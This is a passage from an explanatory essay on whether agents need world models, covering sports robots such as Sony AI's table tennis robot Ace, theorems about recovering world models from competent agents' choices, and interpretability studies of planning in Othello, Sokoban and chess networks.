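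| Badminton, without predictor | Nothing | None | 33 of 46 |

The two badminton robots provide the best direct comparison because they had the same body, rewards and training schedule. The version without a predictor received the shuttlecock's current position and five earlier ones, covering a tenth of a second. Liu and colleagues call its performance "comparable", which overstates it, because a gap of 42 to 33 would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally good. The version without a predictor also hit more softly, at 8.2 m/s on average against 11.1, and Liu and colleagues chose the version with a predictor for rallies with people. They attribute the gap mainly to timing, since a policy without a target must also determine when to swing.

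Still, a robot with no separate predictor returned more than 70 per cent of the shuttlecocks, so it did not need one for most shots. The comparison also makes prediction look slightly more useful than it is, because the Kalman filter supplied a target racket angle as well as a forecast.

This robot is "prediction-free" only after training. During training, the simulator used the point where each shuttlecock would arrive to calculate the rewards. It also passed that point to the critic, a second network that estimates how much reward the policy will collect.

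Hu and colleagues got a much worse result without a predictor. In simulation, their robot still moved towards the ball but almost never returned it successfully. They acknowledge that the ball's future position can be inferred from its past ones, but found that a single policy struggled to do this while also controlling a whole body. The badminton robot may have managed better because Liu and colleagues taught it footwork first and hitting second. When they skipped the footwork stage, training failed completely, even with a known target, until they reduced random exploration. Removing the predictor therefore shows what a robot can learn without it under one training method, and a better method may achieve more.

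The badminton robot also prepares its legs for each hit. When the shuttlecock is nearby, it takes short steps before drawing back the racket. When the shuttlecock is far away, it starts a long stride and the backswing together. About a tenth of a second before contact, the torque in its hip, knee and ankle peaks as it pushes off. The Kalman filter predicts only the shuttlecock's motion, and no separate component predicts the motion of the robot's own body. The policy learned these preparations in a simulator that calculated the consequences of every movement.

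By August 2026 a humanoid robot could play singles tennis against a former professional, Zheng Jie. According to Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026), the robot traded forehands and backhands with Zheng, fell on its back while chasing a high, looping ball, and got up within seconds.

### Ace, from simulator to match

Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony AI, has the strongest record against people. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals, as Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reported. Between February and April 2026 it played eight professionals and beat seven at least once, according to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). They included Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist once ranked fifth in the world. *Hardware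 Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) gives the score as eight of nine, probably because it counts twice a player who appeared on two dates. External umpires officiated at the matches against four of the eight players, and Ace beat each of those four at least once.

Ace is an arm with six joints on a base that slides in two directions. Nine ordinary cameras locate the ball 200 times a second, and three vision systems with event-based sensors, which respond only to changes in the scene, measure the ball's spin. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports a delay of 20.2 milliseconds from sensing to movement, compared with about 230 for an elite player. Since the ball often travels between players in less than 250 milliseconds, a person who waited to see the shot would have almost no time to respond.

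Even a robot that reacts this quickly, and could follow Brooks's advice to keep looking at the world, benefits from anticipation because its arm takes 0.8 seconds to complete a full swing and return. As the training shots approached professional speed, Sony AI added a reward for moving early to where the ball was going to be. The reward was higher the more freely the arm could move at the moment of contact, the more time it had after the bounce, and the less the base still had to travel in that time.

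All the learning took place in simulation. The simulator calculates the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket, using physical formulas with learned corrections. It also needs an accurate model of the robot, so Mukai and colleagues measured how each joint responds to commands, including the delay. They aimed to predict the racket's position to within 0.4 centimetres, a tenth of the ball's diameter.

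As with the badminton robot, the critic received perfect information from the simulator, while the policy received only the kind of measurements available in a match. In the 2026 version, the policy has about 4.5 million weights and the critic about 51.5 million. The policy also takes an instruction that sets the direction (left, right or down the middle) and one of three kinds of spin, which gives nine types of shot. The policy used in the 2025 matches ran on the real robot with no further training.

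Peter Dürr, the lead engineer, did not expect this to work and says the policy learned to anticipate the ball's trajectory. Hirano had the same impression from across the table, saying "it felt like it was already waiting there". Neither remark shows whether Ace plans or follows a heuristic, because both could produce the same play.

Serves work differently, because they come from a search done before the match. A program tries many serving motions in the simulator to find fast serves with heavy spin, and the engineers discard those that fail on the real robot.

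### Where the simulator's knowledge goes

Ace does not use the simulator when it plays. One can argue that it no longer has a model, like the heating regulator that multiplies by 0.62. Nobody can query Ace's policy to find out where the ball would land if the racket were tilted another five degrees. If the air in the hall became thinner, the policy would have no stored value for air density to update.

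One can also argue that training has compiled the model into the policy, much as source code is compiled into a program that runs without it. The best evidence is an error that Ace's engineers found in their physics model, which overestimated the drag on very fast shots. Dürr describes smashes that land on the table in simulation but fly too far in reality. A policy trained with too much drag will hit too hard in real air, and someone who measured the overshoot could estimate the drag used in training. A model can therefore be recovered from Ace's policy, but its drag matches the simulator better than the real world.

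The compiled model may be incomplete, because training in different simulators could produce the same stroke. Ace's nine types of shot should reveal more of the model than a single type would, because each depends on the ball's flight and spin in a different way. Engineers also often vary the physics at random during training so that the policy works in a range of conditions. Liu and colleagues changed the shuttlecock's drag from shot to shot when training the policy without a predictor, so there was no single drag value to compile. That policy may instead have learned to estimate the drag from the six positions it receives.

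The two readings are compatible because they use "world model" in different senses. The explicit model is gone, but at least part of a recoverable model remains. Only experiments on Ace's network could show whether it also has a represented model, for example of the coming bounce.

In practice, the difference matters most when the model is wrong. Sony AI improved Ace mostly by correcting the simulator and retraining the policy. *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot* (Bi, Conti and colleagues, 2026), also from Sony AI, describes a policy that takes the ball's predicted future as an input. A physics simulator supplies the prediction during training. On the real robot, a neural network trained on about 100,000 recorded trajectories replaces the simulator, and the policy stays unchanged. The network takes 12 past readings of the ball's position and spin and predicts the next 60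 states, about 0.3 seconds of flight. Bi and colleagues report that this narrows the gap between simulated and real performance.

Only an explicit model allows such a swap, and even here the model covers only part of the dynamics the policy depends on. The recorded trajectories end when a racket next hits the ball, so the new network predicts the incoming ball but not the robot's own return. If the simulator modeled returns inaccurately, the error would remain in the policy until it was retrained.

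### Learning to predict and act together

Some robots do without a physics simulator. *SpikePingpong* (2025) describes a table tennis robot that learned to strike the ball by imitation from real-world data. In August 2026, AgiBot's humanoid A3 rallied with the Olympic champion Ding Ning using a system of the same name. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports the company's claim that the robot predicts the ball's trajectory, then computes a whole-body movement. A robot can therefore learn from real data and still use prediction during play.

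World-action models go further and learn prediction and action jointly. Zhu explains them through a joint probability distribution over the next action a and the next observation o′, given the history h. It can be factored in two ways:

p(a, o′ | h) = p(a | h) p(o′ | h, a) = p(o′ | h) p(a | h, o′)

In the first factorization, a policy proposes an action and a forward model predicts what the robot will see as a result. In the second, the system predicts what it will see next, such as the racket meeting the ball, and an inverse model infers the action that would produce that observation. A single network can learn all four terms. Ordinary video is enough to train p(o′ | h), the prediction of the next observation, because this term requires no record of actions, and there is far more video than robot data.

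A robot trained jointly to predict observations and choose actions may not make predictions while it acts. Some world-action models only share internal representations between the two tasks, so they could output an action without generating the predicted observation. Prediction would then have shaped the policy during training, as the simulator shaped Ace's. If the robot instead generates several possible futures and picks the action that leads to the best one, it has an explicit world model and performs search.

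The predictors in *PACE* and in Bi and colleagues' robot are much narrower than this. They learn how the ball moves, and until contact the robot's actions don't affect that. The robot can use such a forecast to decide where to be, but not to choose between two strokes, because the forecast doesn't include the effect of either one. The planner that caught hand-thrown balls could compare movements because it combined a forecast of the ball with a model of the robot's arm.

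## Proofs that general agents contain world models

Someone who measured how far Ace's smashes overshoot could estimate the air drag in the simulator where it was trained. Several theorems generalize this kind of inference by showing how much an observer could learn about an environment from an agent that performs well in it.

The oldest of these proofs is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, often summarized as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator responds to a system's states so as to keep some outcome steady. Conant and Ashby measured steadiness by entropy, which is low when the outcome is predictable. As Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem is much weaker than its slogan. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimizes entropy must take the same action each time it sees a given state, instead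 of choosing at random. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model, but it may assign the same action to every state. For example, if keeping a valve shut holds a tank at the right level in all weather, a valve that is always shut is a good regulator and counts as a model of the weather.

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, has more content. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) describes it as a formal version of the same requirement for linear control systems. A controller that must completely cancel a lasting disturbance, even if the engineer's figures for the system are slightly off, has to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. The heating regulator that multiplies by 0.62 contains no such copy. If a steady draught takes half a degree an hour from the room, the temperature settles about 1.2 degrees below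 target, because the regulator adds extra heat only while the room is too cold. An engineer can fix this by adding a running total of past deviations, which grows until it supplies the missing heat and then stays level. This running total is the internal model. It captures only the fact that the draught is constant, and includes nothing about the walls or the boiler.

### What counts as a general agent

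Richens and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible agent reveals far more than this. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of such sub-goals, or several sequences joined by "or". The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In one example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding an engineer.

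The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns a definite action. Its competence is defined by a maximum goal depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy completes a repair 60 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must complete it at least 54 per cent of the time. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent was built or trained.

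### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose a robot works in a building where a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. A researcher who doesn't know this figure can get it from the robot's policy by offering the robot bets.

The researcher asks the robot to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt, and to finish with either at most six openings or more than six. The robot's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. It can't influence the count after that, because each push has the same probability of opening the door, so its success depends on choosing the more likely outcome at the start. The researcher then repeats the request with other thresholds.

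| Threshold | Chance of at most this many openings | Chance of more | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | At most 8 |

An optimal robot switches sides at seven out of ten, which gives an estimate of 0.7. The published algorithm subtracts half an opening first, which gives 0.65, and Richens and colleagues use both versions in their proof. Any true probability between about 0.645 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, so ten trials can't narrow it down further. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

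The researcher looks only at the robot's first action under each goal, so the robot never has to push the door. That action is informative because the researcher assumes the robot would choose well. The researcher can still learn a good deal from a robot that sometimes chooses badly. In this example, a robot with a failure rate below 0.38 must still switch at exactly seven, and one with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at six, seven or eight.

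### How accurate the recovered model is

If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

For a transition with p = 0.5 and an agent that never does worse than the best policy up to depth 51, the error bound is the square root of 0.5/50, or 0.1. Depth 51 allows 25 trials because each trial has two sub-goals (take the action in the right state, then get the specified outcome) and the opening choice adds one more. If the agent's failure rate at that depth were 0.5, the bound would be about 0.14. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the agent would have to be flawless up to depth 5,001. Richens and colleagues show that the error falls faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n, when the failure rate is close to zero.

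The guarantee is weakest for rare events. If an event's probability p is 0.01, a flawless agent at depth 51 may be off by 0.02, which is twice p. The agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the definition of competence.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of data, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, and queried them with goals of increasing depth. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

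| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The algorithm recovered better models from more experienced agents. Deeper questions helped up to a point, beyond which the remaining error probably came from gaps in what the agent had learned. The most useful finding is that the algorithm recovered a fairly accurate model even though the theorem guaranteed nothing, because every agent failed completely at some goals and so had a worst-case failure rate of 1.

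However, these agents were model-based, so each learned an explicit model by exploring and used it to plan. The algorithm saw only the agents' choices, but the agents were already known to contain models. The experiment shows that the extraction works on imperfect agents, but not whether agents trained without a model also contain one.

The paper was titled *General agents need world models* in the conference proceedings (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but the final version replaces "need" with "contain". The new word fits the proof better, because the proof shows that the policy contains the information, not that the agent needs to consult it.

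### Agents with short horizons or a single goal

A second theorem in the paper concerns myopic agents, which are optimal only for goals that their next action immediately achieves or misses. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's policy gives no bound on any of the environment's transition probabilities.

Suppose a robot that wants the door open immediately pushes it instead of pulling. An observer learns that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling, but both might work 99 per cent of the time, 1 per cent of the time, or never. The proof relies on environments like these, in which every action has the same effect. Every policy is optimal there, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't infer them from the policy. Sequences of sub-goals solve this problem by letting a researcher compare one action's chance of success with fixed thresholds, as the bets on ten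 pushes do.

Still, learning that pushing is at least as good as pulling rules out every world where pulling is better. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an observer learns about the environment in this way from one optimal policy. The agent's only task is to collect reward that depends on the states it visits. The observer initially treats all possible transition functions as equally likely.

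With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. In almost every environment exactly one of them is optimal, and each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which one is optimal therefore rules out all but 1/mⁿ of the environments, which amounts to n log₂ m bits of information. For an environment with 20 states and five actions, like the one in the experiment, that is about 46 bits. Describing that environment completely could take 1,900 separate probabilities, so one optimal policy provides only about a fortieth of a bit for each. An agent with a single goal must therefore carry some information about its world, but much less than an agent that can be given many goals.

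### Agents that randomize or cannot see

The theorem assumes that agents never choose at random and always see the true state. In February 2026 Santiago Cifuentes removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

A robot that flips a coin to choose a side in each bet about the door succeeds half the time, because one of the two outcomes must happen. Even the best policy can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-flipper's failure rate is never worse than 0.5, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes proved that the choices of any agent with a failure rate below 0.5 reveal its environment. For such an agent, the researcher looks for the threshold at which it starts to choose the other side more than half the time. The guaranteed accuracy is lower than for a deterministic agent. For p = 0.5 and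 25 trials, the error can reach 0.18 for a randomizing agent that never fails, compared with 0.1 for a deterministic one.

Cifuentes also proved that the result holds when the agent gets only partial observations, even if every state looks the same to it. An agent that can't tell where it is can still achieve the goals in the proof because they have no deadline. A robot that wanders at random and tries every action will eventually have pushed the door ten times, and wandering works as well as any other method. The goals also refer to the true states, so the robot can achieve them without realizing it. The robot only needs to know which total is likelier, so that it can make the opening bet.

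Cifuentes notes that the result could fail if goals were defined by what the agent observes. In that case, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions if all states looked alike. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the proof, because random wandering would no longer be optimal.

The third extension reduces the number and complexity of the goals. Written out as sequences, the goal "at most six openings in ten pushes" and its alternative cover all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. With 25 trials there are more than 33 million. Cifuentes needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences, such as a run of openings or a run of failures. An optimal robot would choose to try for 33 openings in a row over ten failures in a row, but would choose ten failures over 34 openings. Those two choices place p between about 0.697 and 0.701.

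These goals are simple to write down but very demanding. Ten failures in a row have a probability of about six in a million, and so do the long runs of openings. Because the failure rate compares an agent with the best possible policy, the agent has to rank these remote chances correctly even though it would almost never achieve either outcome. Researchers could not check this by watching the robot try, so to apply the theorem to a real agent, they would have to assume this competence or infer it from performance on easier goals.

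### Can a real agent be this reliable?

The closest thing to a published rebuttal is *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which disputes the assumption that one failure rate applies to every goal of a given depth. A web agent may be very good at searching a shop's catalogue but very bad at filling in its checkout form. Its worst-case failure rate is then very high, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about its model of the catalogue either.

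They also studied deterministic policies that are less than optimal and choose each action from the current state and goal alone. They proved that for any failure rate below 1, such a policy fails more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal.

If an agent is 99 per cent as good as possible at each sub-goal, and its shortfalls multiply, then at depth 69 it succeeds only half as often as the best policy. Its guaranteed error for p = 0.5 is smallest at a depth of about 100, where it is roughly 0.12, and then rises again. Richens and colleagues correctly write that for any failure rate below 1, a deep enough goal yields a model as accurate as one likes. But that result holds the failure rate fixed as depth increases, whereas this agent's failure rate rises too quickly for deeper goals to keep improving the model.

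The objection limits the theorem's guarantee but does not refute the theorem. The theorem holds at any single depth, and its proof uses only about n goals for each transition, not all the goals of that depth. Lu and colleagues' impossibility proof also does not cover agents with memory. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the algorithm worked on agents whose worst-case failure rate was 1, so it can recover a world model even when the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

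Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In their bets, the agent chooses between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. The table compares the guaranteed errors for p = 0.5 and 25 trials.

| Result | No failures | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, deterministic agent | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Cifuentes, agent that may randomize | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
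| Lu and colleagues, single transition | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Certifying single transitions gives much better accuracy when failures are rare. The advantage disappears at a failure rate of about 0.2, and at 0.4 the guarantee is uninformative, since any estimate lies within 0.5 of the truth. With 25 trials, 12 and 11 successes are almost equally likely, so an agent that is only slightly careless can choose either. The failure rates in the table refer to different sets of goals, so the comparison is only approximate.

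A more basic limitation is that the certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. Engineers can therefore use it to audit an agent in an environment they already understand, but not to discover how an unfamiliar environment works.

### When the environment itself changes

All these agents face new goals in a fixed environment, whereas Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem is about agents that face a changing environment. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the idea behind the proof. If an agent keeps performing well when someone disturbs the variables that affect its reward, it must take account of how those variables affect the reward. If it also performs well when someone disturbs the causes of those variables, it must take account of those causes too. Repeating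 this argument covers everything upstream of the reward, and a researcher can reconstruct the causal structure from the agent's policies under many different disturbances.

An example shows why this takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose the roof vent in an automated greenhouse opens at the same instant the fan starts. An agent that can predict both events from its own actions can plan for any goal involving them without knowing which triggers the other, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. But if an electrician disconnects the fan, the agent needs to know which triggers the other to predict whether the vent will still open. Richens and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to prove that an agent can perform perfectly on every goal in its environment without knowing the direction of such causes.

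### From a recoverable model to an explicit one

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". Their theorem shows that if a model-free method produces a general agent, that agent will have a recoverable model. It doesn't show that model-free methods fail, or that the agent's model is explicit.

As with the family's heating table, an agent can reveal how its environment works without using a world model. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. For 25 trials, a programmer who knew the probabilities could store the right opening bet for each combination and each threshold in about 50,000 entries. After placing its bet, the table's agent would move at random, which is optimal for these goals because they have no deadline. A researcher could question this agent and recover every transition probability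 to within 0.1, even though it predicts nothing. The agent would be useless at almost anything else, such as fetching a tool by the shortest route.

The table also weakens a suggestion by Richens and colleagues about emergent capabilities, which are abilities a system shows without having been trained for them. They propose that an agent that learns enough simple tasks will know enough about the world to generalize, in principle, to any task. The table's agent has that knowledge in the sense that someone else could extract it and plan with it, but the agent itself has no way to do so.

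A good reply, though not part of the theorem, is that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially, so beyond the smallest depths no physical table could list an answer for each. An agent that handled them all would have to compute its answers from something much smaller. In the example, the 2,000 transition probabilities are an obvious candidate, and an agent that worked out its bets from them would be close to having an explicit model. This is probably the best argument for expecting a model inside a very general agent, but it depends on the agent being competent at an enormous range of goals, and the proofs require a much smaller set. Cifuentes showed that even fewer and simpler goals are enough to recover the model, which strengthens the theorem but also makes it easier for a table to satisfy its conditions.

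Compact alternatives to a simulator may also exist. An agent could combine a few learned rules that happen to give good answers across most goals, much as the regulator represents a house and a boiler with a single number. If the answers were good enough, a researcher would recover the same probabilities from this agent as from a planner. Researchers would have to look inside the agent to tell which kind it was.

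*What Capable Agents Must Know* tries to close part of the gap with theorems about an agent's memory. These theorems also use bets, here on what will follow certain actions, and require only a low average rate of loss. Suppose the stiff door opens nine times in ten after a dry week and once in ten after a wet one, and the robot has to bet on the door from its memory of the weather. If its memory were in the same state after both kinds of week, it would have to bet the same way and would often lose in at least one case. The memory of an agent that rarely loses such bets must therefore be in different states after histories that make different outcomes likely.

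This goes beyond recoverability because it concerns the agent's internal state as well as its choices. The assumption is also more realistic because it requires good performance only on average. But in this example, an agent could satisfy the condition with one bit that records "dry" or "wet", which is not a simulator. The tasks are also prediction tasks, so it isn't very surprising that an agent has to store predictive information to do well at them. The theorems don't establish whether ordinary tasks involve enough bets of this kind.

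The recovered model may also differ from what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues aim to recover the true environment, which is possible only because they assume that the agent performs well in it. They also consider an agent that acts consistently with its own model, in which case the same algorithm returns that model, including any errors. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that the agent has one.

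The theorem implies that producing a general agent is at least as hard as learning how its environment works, because training has to supply that information in whatever form the agent holds it. Using heuristics does not remove this requirement for an agent that must pursue many goals. If nobody can learn an accurate model of the environment, there is no guarantee that an agent will succeed at long sequences of new tasks.

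### Why the outfielder is exempt

The theorem does not cover an outfielder who cancels optical acceleration, because that rule serves a single fixed goal. The bets in the proof require a policy that accepts different goals, since the researcher learns about the environment from how the first action changes with the goal. Richens and colleagues compare this need for several goals with the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour, which requires seeing the agent act in several environments.

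The fielder's one policy gives some information about the world. Someone who learned that it works could rule out worlds where balls swerve at random or hang in the air, but they couldn't work out the strength of gravity.

The theorem does not require fielders to have a model for this task, but they may use one anyway, and experiments such as those with altered gravity can test whether they do. Fielders also do more than run to where the ball is going. Suppose a coach asked a player to choose between catching at least seven of the next ten long drives and catching fewer than seven. Cancelling optical acceleration would not help the player choose, because the choice depends on how often a drive is within reach. Postma and colleagues' players showed some knowledge of this kind when they gave up on a ball before reaching full speed.

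## Neural networks examined for models and planning

The theorems about general agents rely only on an agent's behavior. To find out whether an agent stores a model and consults it, researchers have to examine its internal workings. In an artificial neural network, they can record every activation, meaning every number the network computes between input and output, but it is difficult to work out what these numbers represent.

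### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. In the house where a neural network runs the boiler, an engineer might record 32 activations on each of a thousand nights and note whether the walls were cold, mild or warm. The probe learns 32 weights for each of these three answers. For each answer, it multiplies the activations by that answer's weights and adds up the products, then picks the answer with the highest total. If it is usually right about nights it was not trained on, the activations contain information about the walls' temperature.

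This classifier, called a linear probe, is deliberately simple because a more powerful one might calculate the wall temperature itself from weather readings that the network merely passes along. As a further check, researchers train the same probe on the raw input, or on a network with random weights, and compare the scores.

Even a good probe shows only that the information is present. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs many steps ahead, even though counting in twos takes no planning.

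Researchers therefore also intervene, changing the activations and watching what the network does. They might add the probe's weights for "cold" to the activations, set some activations to zero, or copy in activations from a run on a different input (activation patching). If adding the "cold" weights makes the boiler start earlier, the network was using the information. Any large disturbance may change a network's behaviour, so careful researchers also try random changes of the same size.

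### The board inside an Othello network

Kenneth Li and colleagues popularized probing and altering a network's activations with *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small language model on the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. The model was given only lists of moves and learned to predict legal ones. A non-linear probe could read the board's contents from the model's activations with high accuracy, though linear probes did poorly. When the researchers altered the activations to match a different board, the model's predictions changed to fit that board.

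A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Because the player to move changes every turn, the activity that represents a black disc on odd moves represents a white one on even moves. A single linear probe therefore cannot read a disc's colour, but it can read whose disc it is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that such a probe works even on a network with one layer. A simple linear change to the activations was also enough to alter the predicted moves, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts.

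So a probe can fail because the researcher tested for the wrong variable. The Othello network has an internal model of the current board, and it must have learned something about how discs flip, since it works out the board from the moves. But these experiments do not show that it predicts the boards that possible future moves would produce.

### A Sokoban agent that forms plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in predictor. The agent's network has three layers of memory laid out like the puzzle's 8 × 8 grid, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. The network runs through the layers three times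 before every move, and each run is called a "tick". Earlier researchers had noticed that agents of this design solve more levels when they get extra time before moving, which suggests planning but could have other causes.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They probed each square for two facts about the future:

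- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

The board alone doesn't reveal either fact, because both depend on what the agent does later. The probes had only 160 weights each (32 for each of five classes, the four directions and "never") but did far better than probes given the raw board. Drawn as arrows, their outputs formed mostly connected paths from boxes to targets.

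The paths grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often in several places at once. In 1,000 episodes, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. As the ticks passed, the probes' readings matched its later behaviour more closely. A fixed habit would probably not need this time to develop. Across training, the versions of the agent with more readable plans also gained more from extra time.

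For the interventions, the researchers built 200 levels of each of two types, all with a short and a long route. They added the probe's weights for "never" along the short route and its weights for a direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often this made the agent solve the level by the long route, compared with random changes of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Random change | Agent pushes a box the long way | Random change |
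|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the agent also filled in the rest of the long route by itself. This is strong evidence that it acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists of selected examples in which the agent planned an appealing but impossible route and then replaced it.

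### One path or several?

Two other studies of agents of the same design help explain how this happens. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had already found a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. It also found that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which came after Bush and colleagues' study, traced the planning to particular weights.

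They found that the network needs no probe to decode it. Many of its channels (a channel is one number for each square) stand for a single direction. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which a box will move right. Plans form in four steps:

1. The network activates a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
2. Small sets of weights extend each path. If "right" is active on one square, they activate it on the next square to the right, which is where the box would be after the push.
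3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same weights carry it back along the path and erase the dead end.
4. Where two paths leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Erasing the stored activity of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Steering the agent's own movements through the channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent with probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

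The agent therefore does more than extend one path. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, and one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers set the weights between the two competing channels to zero, both routes stayed active. But the agent doesn't add up the penalties along each route and compare the totals, as a textbook planner would. It lost 0.1 points for every step in training, yet the activity along a path contains no measure of its length. Short routes usually win because they join a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. This is a limited form of search, since the agent generates alternatives and selects among them, but the selection depends partly on which route connects first.

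The extension weights also contain part of a world model. They encode where a push moves a box, and the agent relies on them to choose actions. Multiplying them by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four more networks from separate training runs.

The network's design favours this result, because its memory has the shape of the puzzle and it repeats its computation before every move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without that memory and in a simplified Pac-Man game. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

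### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers and is still rated above 2600 on the website Lichess. It has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what information it stores at each one.

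Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version did not. They numbered both players' moves in one sequence, so the third move is the solver's second. For each puzzle, they found a slightly altered position that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version. They then ran the network on the original position, replacing its activations for one square with those from the altered position.

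In the tenth layer, doing this at the third move's destination square reduced the chance of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent. A single connection in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it, had an effect at least equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 per cent in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random weights.

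The network clearly uses information about a future move, but it may not find that move by simulating the game. A familiar tactic such as a sacrifice followed by checkmate determines both moves, and a network could recognise the whole pattern. The selection of puzzles favoured such cases. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection. The effects were weaker in the other selected puzzles.

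Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 puzzles that have two roughly equal solutions. Disturbing the third move of one solution often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compared the consequences of both. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, but acknowledges that sophisticated pattern matching could still explain the results.

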